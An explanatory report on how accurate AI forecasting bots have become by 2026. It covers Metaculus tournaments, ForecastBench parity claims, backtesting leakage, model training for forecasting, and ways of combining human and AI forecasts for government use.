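The best evidence about what makes bots accurate concerns the underlying model, because Metaculus can change the model without changing the rest of the bot. In spring 2026 it ran eight pairs of its simple bots, and in every pair the version that did more reasoning scored higher. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be one in 256, but the comparisons were not fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions. A newer model did not always score higher. The bot using GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points and the one using GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6, a difference that could easily be luck.

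Scaffolds have become more useful as models have improved. In the second quarter of 2025, one of Metaculus's simple bots came second overall, and Metaculus concluded that the choice of model mattered more than the scaffold. By spring 2026, its best simple bot was 18th of 173. Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the top five bots with scaffolds beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question, while new models were adding about 0.9 points a month, which implies a lead of six to twelve months. This range probably overstates the benefit of scaffolds, since the top five bots were partly lucky. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

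Evidence about individual techniques is much weaker. After the autumn tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 developers, of whom 29 had won prizes. It repeated the survey in spring 2026, and its *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* reports how 33 features of the bots correlated with their scores. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Technique | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
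|---|---|---|
| Using more research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38, among winners | +0.02 |
| Capping forecasts | +0.48, among winners | −0.03 |
| Combining several forecasts | 86% of winners did this | −0.19 |

The spring correlations came from at most 42 bots. Four of the 33 features passed the usual test of statistical significance, but one or two would be expected to pass by chance, and none passed after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. Using GPT-5.4 had the highest correlation, at +0.42. Only prize winners had to answer the survey, so the results are also weak evidence about why bots fail. Teams that combine forecasts may differ from the others in many ways that the survey could not separate, so the last row does not show that repeated runs do harm.

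A more controlled experiment suggests that no single scaffold is best for every model. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, ran the same models and prompts on the same past questions, once in its own scaffold and once in each model developer's software kit. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.009 better in its developer's kit, at about four times the cost, while Claude Opus 4.8's score did not change significantly at a matched level of effort.

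### Training a model to forecast

Developers can also train the model itself on questions whose answers are known. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) generated such questions from about 248,000 news articles. One model wrote up to three questions per article, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. A second model checked that the article settled each question and removed clues to the answer, which appeared word for word in more than 40% of the questions that had passed the earlier checks. About 52,000 of the original 745,000 questions remained.

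The team then used reinforcement learning to train a small model with 8 billion parameters. The model answered each question several times, each time stating its confidence *q* that the answer was right. A correct answer scored 1 − (1 − *q*)², plus a bonus of 1, and a wrong answer scored −*q*². Training made the model more likely to reason as it had in its higher-scoring attempts.

Without the bonus, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average reward of only 0.01, even if the model states its confidence correctly. A model trained this way answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its attempts. The bonus raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4% of attempts. Because the bonus does not depend on *q*, the model still does best by stating its true chance of being right.

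The model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times its size, on 302 later questions from news outlets the team had not used in training. It also improved on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, but still scored worse than a few larger models.

Single outcomes are a noisy training signal. A model that gives a die a one-in-six chance of landing on six is right, but whenever a six comes up it scores worse than a model that assigned 100%. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) therefore trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to match market prices, using the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. Its forecasts came closer to market prices than those of the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this does not show that they were more accurate. A model trained to match prices will also learn the market's errors, which is a particular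 concern for AI questions on which little money has been bet.

### Why tests on past questions mislead

Backtesting, or testing a forecaster on questions that have already resolved, gives results within hours, but the system may have access to the answers. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. A search can return pages written after the event, or the model's training data can include the event. Asked today who would win the 2022 football World Cup, a model will answer "Argentina" with near certainty. Date filters on ordinary search engines do not fully keep later information out of searches, because publishers update old pages and later events affect the ranking of results.

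An early claim of superhuman forecasting has been disputed. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* presented a bot called FiveThirtyNine, which had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). The bot scored 0.0999 without Platt scaling, a statistical adjustment to its probabilities that the team had not applied to the crowd's forecasts. An informal check on different questions failed to reproduce the result, and critics suspected that the bot's searches had returned information published after the forecast dates.

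Searching a frozen archive can keep a model from finding information published after the simulated date of its forecast. Ye and colleagues stored about 18 million Reddit posts and comments and blocked everything written after that date. They used models that were older than the questions. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. But it made forecasts worse where Reddit contained only speculation. The team also selected markets that Reddit users had already discussed in detail, so the average benefit would probably be smaller on other questions.

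FutureSearch uses a similar frozen copy of the web to test changes to its system on 1,907 past questions, at about $1 per question. It still treats live tournaments as the real test, because a team that keeps adjusting a system to one set of questions can end up fitting it to the quirks of that set.

In a live test, nobody knows the answers when the bots forecast, so neither the models nor their searches can contain them. Metaculus also hides the Pros' forecasts so that bots cannot copy them. However, live tests take longer to produce results and include fewer questions. On 1,810 past questions, FutureSearch led its strongest rival by 0.010, with a margin of error of about ±0.003. In spring 2026, bots and Pros both answered 99 questions. With that many questions, the margin would be about ±0.013 if the scores varied as much, so a real lead of 0.010 could easily go unnoticed.

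### When the number is a mistake

Some of the worst scores come from simple errors rather than poor judgement, as bots sometimes treat an open question as settled. For example, a question about whether something will happen before a certain date may count only new events, but a bot finds a report of an earlier one and answers 99%. One developer lost 90 points this way. On the Anthropic question, a bot might have read that the government had made the designation and stopped there, although a court could still have suspended it before May 1. An official who trusted the bot's forecast might not have prepared for a suspension.

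Misread units can be just as damaging. The open-source bot nostreambot lost 80 points on one question because of such an error. If a table lists losses from AI-enabled attacks as 900, in millions of dollars, and a bot reads the figure as billions, it will wrongly put the losses above LEAP's $100 billion threshold for major harm. A specialist would probably notice the mistake, but an official looking at 200 forecasts might not.

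A system can also fail to produce a forecast without reporting the failure. One developer added an expensive model that used up the day's budget in about four questions, and the program then submitted 50% for every question after that. To an official, 50% looks like a judgement that the evidence is evenly balanced, which would be alarming on a question about a rare disaster. A message that there is no forecast would be more useful to the official. Tournaments that reward total scores encourage developers to submit a number anyway. Another developer, whose bot gave no answer when its research was thin, thought that this had probably hurt its score.

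A forecast can change because the system has changed. One developer switched to Claude Opus 4.6 halfway through the spring season and found it overconfident. If a ministry followed such a system's weekly estimate of the probability of an AI incident, a jump from 10% to 25% might reflect only the new model. Officials would need to know which version produced each number, and ideally see both versions' answers for the week of the change.

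Average scores can hide these errors. When FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort in the two scaffolds, the developer's kit did better on 51% of the questions but had the worse average, because its bad misses were larger. An official who relies on a single forecast could get one of those misses, so it is worth having someone check the system's sources and its reading of the question before acting on the forecast.

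## How accurate AI forecasters are compared with the best humans

Despite such mistakes, by 2026 the best bots had become almost as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The most reliable evidence comes from FutureEval, where bots and Pros answer the same questions at about the same time. Results from ForecastBench and from the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone, suggest the same but are harder to interpret.

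### Bots against Metaculus's Pros

Metaculus ran its spring 2026 tournament from January 7 to April 15, with 297 scored questions on subjects such as petrol prices, elections and whether OpenAI would file to go public. It released a question every two hours and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer. Ten Pros also answered 99 of these questions, which Metaculus had chosen largely at random. The Pros had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and comments. Metaculus hid these forecasts and comments from the bots, which forecast in the last 90 minutes of the three days.

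Metaculus then compared a team of ten bots with a team of ten Pros. It picked the bots by their scores on questions the Pros had not answered, so a bot could not earn a place through lucky guesses on the 99 shared questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score works like the peer score with only two participants. For example, if the bots gave a 60% probability to what happened and the Pros gave it 75%, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22.

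| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer score is from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The interval beside it is calculated from his reported p-value of 0.935.

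In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team's average score was equivalent to giving about 57% to something that happened when the Pros had given it 70%. In spring 2026, it was equivalent to giving about 69%. An improvement of that size is very unlikely to be luck. It is also surprising, because the bots had shown no clear progress against the Pros over the first four seasons, even though the underlying models were improving.

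The best individual Pros still outscore the best bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot, and in summer four did. Individual rankings depend more on luck than the team comparison does, but they matter to a ministry that plans to buy one system rather than combine ten.

In the spring, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The bots nearly matched the Pros' average score because they won their questions by larger margins. One possible explanation is that the Pros were more confident. If the Pros say 95% and the bots say 90%, the Pros score about 5 points more than the bots when the event happens and about 69 points less when it does not.

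The bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numerical questions. The samples are small, and numerical questions are the hardest to score fairly. Some developers had found that when the answer had to be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, their bots could score higher by putting all the probability on whole numbers. The Pros had to draw their forecasts on a screen and could not easily do the same. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it noticed the problem. It also rejects numerical forecasts that fall almost entirely outside the permitted range, so the bots' very worst answers do not lower their scores.

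### Why "not significantly different" does not mean equal

The summer p-value of 0.935 means that if the two teams were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93.5% of the time. So the result gives no reason to think the Pros were better. But the result would also be unsurprising if either the Pros or the bots were really 3 points better. The confidence interval shows this more clearly than the p-value, because it gives the range of true gaps that fit the results reasonably well.

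Bots may still trail the best humans when the difference between them is not statistically significant. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the bots scored −8.9, and the interval just included zero, so the difference was not significant. They then lost heavily in the next two seasons. Metaculus likewise warns that its spring result "should not be confused with a tie".

To show that two teams are about equal, researchers must decide how large a gap would matter and show that the whole interval lies within that limit. If a gap of up to 5 points is acceptable, the spring 2026 result narrowly passes. The summer result fails because its interval is wider, even though its average is closer to zero. The spring result is therefore better evidence that bots and Pros are close.

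A gap of 5 points is roughly the difference between giving 70% and 67% to something that happens. Few decisions about AI policy would depend on that, so for most practical purposes the bot team was as good as the Pros on these questions. Alexander goes slightly further, writing that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions, but the bots have not yet come out ahead in any FutureEval season. If the true gap is 1.25 points and scores keep varying as they did in spring, Metaculus would need about 1,650 shared questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than five years, and the bots would have changed completely by then.

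### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions a season, such as who will win an election in Nepal, according to Alexander. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that the summer Cup was the first won by an AI. An AI system also came second, according to the news agency AFP.

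The London company Mantic won the Cup, according to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов* (2026), a Russian-language article written by an AI agent. The headline, which means "Mantic overtook 676 superforecasters", is wrong because 676 was the number of participants, and anyone can enter the Cup.

The number of participants is also a poor measure of how strong the competition is, because most of them answer too few questions to do well. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses, reports that one of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd in the spring Cup, in the top 3% of 1,130 people. Only 54 of them answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among those 54, below the middle.

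Luck matters a lot in a contest with fifty questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) recorded the summer standings on August 20, when a bot called laertes was first with 661 points and Mantic's was fifth with 533. If Mantic won, the top places changed considerably in the last part of the contest. De Neufville works with Preseen, whose systems compete in the Cup, yet he describes these successes as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head competitions.

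The Cup also rewards diligence more than FutureEval does. A bot can easily answer every question early and keep its forecasts up to date, which is tiring for a volunteer. De Neufville says an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. This emphasis on diligence may explain how bots could win the summer Cup while four Pros beat every bot in FutureEval that summer. A government office with hundreds of questions and a small staff may benefit more from diligence than from a slightly better forecast on each question.

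The autumn Cup runs until January 1, 2027, according to Metaculus (2026), so it has no final result yet.

### ForecastBench's comparison with superforecasters

The claim that AI has reached "parity" comes mainly from ForecastBench. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked first among the AI entrants, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the difference. Two xAI systems had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and Google DeepMind's had 0.14. As with FutureEval, the institute could not detect a difference, but one may still exist.

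*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that the best AI system scores 68.8 on ForecastBench's accuracy index and the typical superforecaster 68.9, compared with 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. The index runs from 0 to 100 and equals 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Always answering 50% gives a score of 50, and a score of 68.9 is equivalent to giving 68.9% to every event that happens and 31.1% to every event that does not. Harford, an economist and columnist, points out that this is much better than guessing but a long way from knowing the future. An official who replaces superforecasters with an equally accurate AI system will still often be surprised.

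The institute scores its two types of question separately. AI systems matched superforecasters in May on the questions that software generates from data series, and by July, 17 entries were ahead of them in preliminary results. These questions suit machines because they mostly require looking up past values and calculating how often similar changes have occurred. The institute considers questions from prediction platforms a better test of judgement because many concern events without close precedents. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on these platform questions.

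In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, Cassi led by 76.6 to 75.6. But the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in those four months without any change in their forecasts. *The Copier Line*, the outside analysis of ForecastBench's market scores, explains why. On the resolved market questions that superforecasters answered, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. The institute adds this difference to the market's average Brier score across all the questions in the benchmark, which was 0.0769 in August. The sum is 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6. As harder questions entered the pool, the market's average score got worse and every forecaster's index fell. Scores from the same day are comparable, but comparing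 April's 80.3 for humans with August's 76.6 for Cassi would wrongly suggest that the humans are still ahead.

### The frozen human baseline

The superforecasters' scores all come from one round in July 2024, when 39 of them answered the questions. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved, and these made up half of their overall score. AI systems had answered as many as 3,076 market questions that the superforecasters had not seen. The institute therefore compares the two groups indirectly, by measuring how far the superforecasters beat the market in 2024 and how far the AI systems have beaten it since.

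Good Judgment objects that this compares constantly improving AI systems with old human forecasts. It adds that the superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although its earlier research found that forecasters do better in teams. The institute similarly acknowledges in its announcement that the human forecasts are old, and says that the statistical extrapolation "grows less reliable over time". It also warns that the ranking may change as more questions resolve, and that the results fit parity better than a win for the AI systems.

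A reader of Bastani and colleagues' earlier report on ForecastBench made the opposite complaint, that it compares a single AI system with the median forecast of a group, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. This objection applies less to Cassi, which itself combines several models. The two complaints partly offset each other, because the superforecasters benefited from having their forecasts combined but not from discussion.

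*The Copier Line* tested one way that the difference in questions could have distorted the result. Forecasters find it easier to improve on a market price when the market is uncertain, so the mix of questions the humans got might have raised or lowered their score. Adjusting for this changed their score by only 0.0006. The adjustment does not show whether market prices in 2026 are as accurate as they were in 2024. If markets have become more accurate, perhaps because bots now trade on them, they are harder to beat and the comparison understates how good the AI systems are, whereas it overstates how good they are if markets have become less accurate.

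The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford reported in October that it was still gathering human forecasts. It had published no results from that round by early December. Good Judgment has already said that another single round would only "reset the clock" on the problem. It would prefer a continuing contest in which decision-makers choose the questions and people can update their forecasts.

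FutureEval already meets part of that demand because it collects new human forecasts every season from Pros who can discuss each question. In July, Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead in those contests as evidence that humans were still ahead. That lead had almost disappeared in the spring results, which Metaculus published in September. The 2024 baseline is a good reason to distrust ForecastBench's exact ranking, but FutureEval uses newer human forecasts, and its best bots and humans also scored close together.

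### Do AI systems add anything to market prices?

ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each market question, so a system could score well by repeating that price. The institute found that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement did not mention this and left open whether the leading systems forecast independently.

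A correlation this high suggests copying but does not prove it. About half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Any sensible forecaster will broadly agree with the market on those, which raises the correlation even if they disagree on the rest.

The institute got better evidence by running its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Their median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than always answering 50%. According to *The Copier Line*, they would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged, so their changes to it made the forecasts worse. These models had no search tools, and better-equipped systems may depend less on the price.

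The leading systems are harder to judge. *The Copier Line* found that none of the 527 entrants demonstrably beat the price, but this result depends on a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) both passed. *The Copier Line* argues that the correction should not apply to these two, because other people had singled them out before the analysis began.

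This argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for ranking first, and that ranking used many of the same questions as the test. Choosing a forecaster this way makes a small p-value much more likely. Cassi's lead over the price would be more convincing if it held up on questions that resolve from now on.

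Entrants could also gain a little by looking up the current price, because the one on the question sheet was ten days old when forecasts were due. Submitting the current price would have scored about 72.3, compared with 70.9 for the old one. Cassi's 76.6 is well above both, so copying alone is unlikely to explain it. Superforecasters saw the old price too, and some mentioned it in their reasoning.

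The Financial Times ran a separate test in July 2026 on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, an AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and its written reasoning showed that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment says its own superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but one correct forecast of a widely expected cut is weak evidence of better judgement. The test covered only about 14 meetings and used past decisions rather than live forecasts. It is some evidence that AI adds little where markets are large and closely watched, but most questions about AI risk have no such market.

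Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket to test six models without search tools or market prices. On the more recent questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecaster who gave every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of "yes" answers, would have scored 0.216. The newer Claude models did no better than the older ones, even though some questions had resolved before the newest model's training data ended, so it may have seen the answers. The paper did not compare the models with Polymarket's prices, so it cannot show whether AI beats the market. Together with the ForecastBench experiment, it suggests that a language model on its own is a mediocre forecaster, and that the good results depend on what the model can look up. An official who asks a chatbot with no search tools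 for a probability is therefore unlikely to get the accuracy of the systems near the top of these rankings.

### What governance would need that the tests have not shown

The tests cover a short period. FutureEval's spring questions opened from January and resolved by the end of May. Cassi took the lead on ForecastBench with an entry dated May 10, 2026, and the institute announced the result on July 16, so the outcomes behind it arrived within about ten weeks. This is long enough for some decisions, such as whether to prepare for a court ruling or a rival's product launch. But a law on AI takes years to pass and is meant to work for years afterward, and the current systems are too new to have been scored over such a period.

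The results also provide very little evidence about how AI forecasters compare with the Pros on questions about AI. FutureEval includes such questions, but Metaculus broke down its spring results by question format, not by topic. A breakdown by topic would be of limited use anyway. If ten of the 99 shared questions were about AI, and scores varied as much as they did overall, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, larger than the Pros' lead in 2024.

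A forecaster with a good average score may still do poorly on a particular topic. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 had similar overall scores of 0.183 and 0.192. On the 34 questions about geopolitics, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, worse than the constant forecast's overall score. Some of this difference is luck, because there were so few questions, but someone choosing between the models by overall score would not have known about it. Forecasts about AI are a particular concern. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, during the year. AI has since solved one. Events with a 5% chance do happen, but Alexander sees this as part of a pattern in which forecasters underestimate AI progress. If humans and bots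 share that bias, a bot could match the best humans and still underestimate AI progress.

Officials often want to know what will happen if they act, for example whether a licensing rule would reduce serious incidents. This requires a conditional forecast, which is the probability of one event given that another happens. According to Alexander, AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The researchers he spoke to thought AI systems had improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters. They expected results from a new test within a few months.

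AI forecasters' accuracy is hardest to judge on rare disasters. About a third of the yes-or-no questions in FutureEval's spring tournament resolved "yes", so the scores mostly reflect skill with fairly common outcomes. If a bot gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated accidents when the true chance of each is 3%, there is about a one-in-five chance that no more than one accident will happen. The bot will then look well calibrated even though it understated the risk by a factor of three. Regulators who want to rely on AI forecasts of rare harms would need a record of many hundreds of such questions, and the short contests in which bots have looked so accurate were not designed to provide one.

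## Combining human and AI forecasts

A ministry that can afford both human forecasters and an AI system can combine them instead of choosing the more accurate one. It can give its forecasters an AI assistant, hoping that the AI will find evidence they missed and that they will catch its mistakes. It can also collect human and AI forecasts separately and combine them by formula, which should improve accuracy if people and machines make different errors. A cheaper option is to combine only the forecasts of many AI systems, so that the errors of individual systems partly cancel.

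### Giving forecasters an AI assistant

The best-known experiment on AI assistance is now mostly of historical interest, because it used GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a chatbot to consult. They instructed one group's assistant to reason like a superforecaster and another's to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group got an older model that gave no numerical forecasts. Both GPT-4-Turbo assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group.

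An assistant designed to give bad advice helped about as much as the superforecasting assistant, which was designed to give good advice. When the researchers left out one unusual question, the superforecasting assistant helped more, but they had not planned that analysis in advance, and with only six questions a single one can change the ranking. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the experiment does not show why the assistants helped. People may have learned useful facts, thought harder because they had to explain themselves, or copied the AI's number. If they copied it, the ministry could save money by asking the AI directly.

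IARPA had tested a similar idea in the late 2010s, before language models were good enough to help. In its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, teams built systems that combined human judgement with machine forecasts, mainly from statistical models of past data. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these systems, SAGE, on which 1,085 people forecast 398 questions over eight months. SAGE showed machine forecasts to some participants and included those forecasts in the final aggregate. It was more accurate than a human-only baseline, and skilled forecasters who saw the machine forecasts did better than those who saw only the historical data.

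A trial with newer models gave much less encouraging results for the average user. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) recruited students and other adults in Berkeley to forecast live Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Participants worked in teams of three but entered their own forecasts. Some teams had no AI, and others had one of four models, from a small version of Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro. Ming then grouped the AI users by how they had worked with it.

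| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four AI models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |

Ming emphasises the nine people who reasoned with the AI and outscored every model. They were more curious and intellectually humble than the other AI users, and better at seeing other people's perspectives. But sorting people after the fact makes it impossible to tell whether reasoning with the AI made them more accurate. All 42 AI users together averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than the 0.147 of people without AI and much worse than the models on their own. Most people would have done better by submitting the AI's forecast unchanged.

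The nine people who used the AI to check a guess would have scored better by always answering 50%. This is worrying because busy officials may well use a chatbot in the same way, though nine people is a very small sample. The best group's score of 0.038 was slightly worse than the market's 0.035, although Ming writes that the group "matched or exceeded" the market. The contracts were live, so participants could have looked up the prices, and Ming does not report checking whether they did. Ming calls the study a pilot and is preparing a larger one that will assign people to different ways of working with the AI.

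### Pooling separate forecasts

One simple way to combine separate human and AI forecasts is to take the median, which extreme answers barely affect. The main alternative is the Good Judgment Project's method, which amounts to averaging the log-odds and multiplying the result by a number *a* above 1. If a person says 70% and an AI says 90%, their average log-odds are 1.52, or 82%. With *a* = 1.5, the combined forecast rises to 91%. Raising the forecast is reasonable if the two have different evidence, such as when the person has talked to officials and the AI has read thousands of court filings. If both have read the same three news articles, raising the forecast counts the same evidence twice.

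Both methods treat the two forecasts as equally good. When one is known to be better, the question is how far the weaker one should move it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, start with an existing forecast *g*, such as a market price, and move it part of the way towards a language model's forecast *f*:

combined forecast = *g* + *λ*(*f* − *g*)

With *λ* = 0.2, a market price of 70% and a model forecast of 55% combine to give 67%. If *y* is the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, the value of *λ* that gives the best average Brier score is

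*λ* = −*M* / *A*, where *M* = average of (*f* − *g*)(*g* − *y*) and *A* = average of (*f* − *g*)²

*M* is negative if the model tends to be below the market when the market is too high and above it when the market is too low. The best *λ* improves the Brier score by *M*²/*A*. For instance, if the model typically differs from the market by 20 percentage points, *A* is 0.04. If *M* is −0.008, the best *λ* is 0.2 and the Brier score improves by 0.0016. Combining the forecasts can help even if the model is less accurate than the market, as long as the model differs from the market in the right direction often enough.

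Tiwari and colleagues tested a version of this method on 4,974 resolved questions from markets, forecasting crowds and statistical series, using four open-weight models that could not search the web. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Adding the models' forecasts still improved the existing ones by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%), but the absolute gain was only about 0.0025, less than the difference that recalibrating a bot can make. Because the models forecast the questions after they had resolved, the team could not completely rule out that the models had learned some outcomes in training. *AIA Forecaster*, which tested a more capable system with search tools, also reported a gain from combining the system's forecasts with market prices.

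In this experiment, the models moved the forecast more where markets or crowds were small, as they often are for questions about AI policy. Showing a model the existing forecast before it answered cut the value of combining the two forecasts by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. It is better to ask the AI first and show it the market price later, if at all.

The best weight has to be estimated from past results, which is a serious limitation for AI risk. Tiwari and colleagues leave the existing forecast unchanged until at least 150 questions have resolved. A regulator asking about serious AI accidents could wait years for that many outcomes. The regulator could use weights estimated from ordinary political and economic questions, but a model that improves on a market's interest rate forecasts may not improve forecasts of unprecedented accidents.

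Another way to set weights is to make forecasters bet on their own accuracy. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026), each model submits a probability and a wager. The payout is the wager times the model's advantage in score over the others, minus a penalty that grows with the square of the wager. The best wager is therefore proportional to the model's expected advantage, or zero if it is expected to do worse than the others. The wagers serve as weights, and in tests they performed about as well as weights set centrally. This method could suit a government that buys forecasts from several companies, since each has an incentive to exaggerate its confidence to gain influence. However, the wagers still have to be learned from questions with known answers.

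### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

How much a crowd gains from averaging depends on how far its members' errors overlap. Take *n* equally accurate forecasters whose errors average out to zero over many questions. Each has an error variance, or average squared error, of *σ*², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. The error variance of their average forecast is

*σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

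As the crowd grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.6, the error of the average of two forecasts has 80% of the variance of a single forecaster's error. With ten forecasters this falls to 64%, and with 274 to 60%. If the errors were uncorrelated, it would be only 10% with ten forecasters.

Wilson reports that in summer 2026, Metaculus's team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The other 264 bots were worse forecasters, and the team's median weighted every bot equally. Shared errors alone cannot explain the drop, because according to the formula, going from ten bots to 274 equally good ones should have helped slightly.

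Weak bots would do little harm, however, if their errors were unrelated. Suppose the ten best bots each have an error variance of 1 and the other 264 each have a variance of 3. If all the errors were unrelated, adding the 264 weak bots would reduce the variance of the average forecast from 0.10 to about 0.01. With a correlation of 0.6, adding them would raise it from 0.64 to about 1.75. The weak bots make the team worse because they tend to be wrong in the same direction. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, since Metaculus uses medians and logarithmic scores, and nobody has shown that the correlation among its bots is 0.6.

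The correlation between bots is probably high. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 bots, mostly with the same short prompt, and other developers used many of the same models and news services.

In the spring results, the benefit of adding bots also ran out quickly. According to Metaculus, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten all scored around −2. The team of four did best, though the differences between these small teams could easily be due to chance. Scores began to fall beyond ten bots and levelled off at around 50 bots. A government office could therefore get most of the benefit by buying a few good systems.

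Those systems should differ from each other. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) analysed 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and found that the best combinations used accurate models that made different errors. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three different leading models became more accurate after reviewing each other's forecasts, but identical copies of one model did not. Some developers already choose models this way. The maker of nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in the spring tournament, included Grok because its forecasts correlated weakly with those of the other models.

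### Two studies of language-model crowds

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) reported that the median forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 human forecasters on 31 live tournament questions. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) found that the average forecast of 15 newer models had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.266 on 208 questions, about twice the 0.132 scored by prices on Manifold, a play-money prediction market.

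Douven explains that the studies compared AI with different kinds of human crowd. The 925 people were mostly ordinary volunteers, and the study used a single set of forecasts made at about the same time. Traders on Manifold chose questions they knew about, reacted to each other and kept updating the price. A group of language models could match the volunteers and still lose badly to the traders. The 2024 study also did not detect a difference, but with only 31 questions it could have missed a sizeable one.

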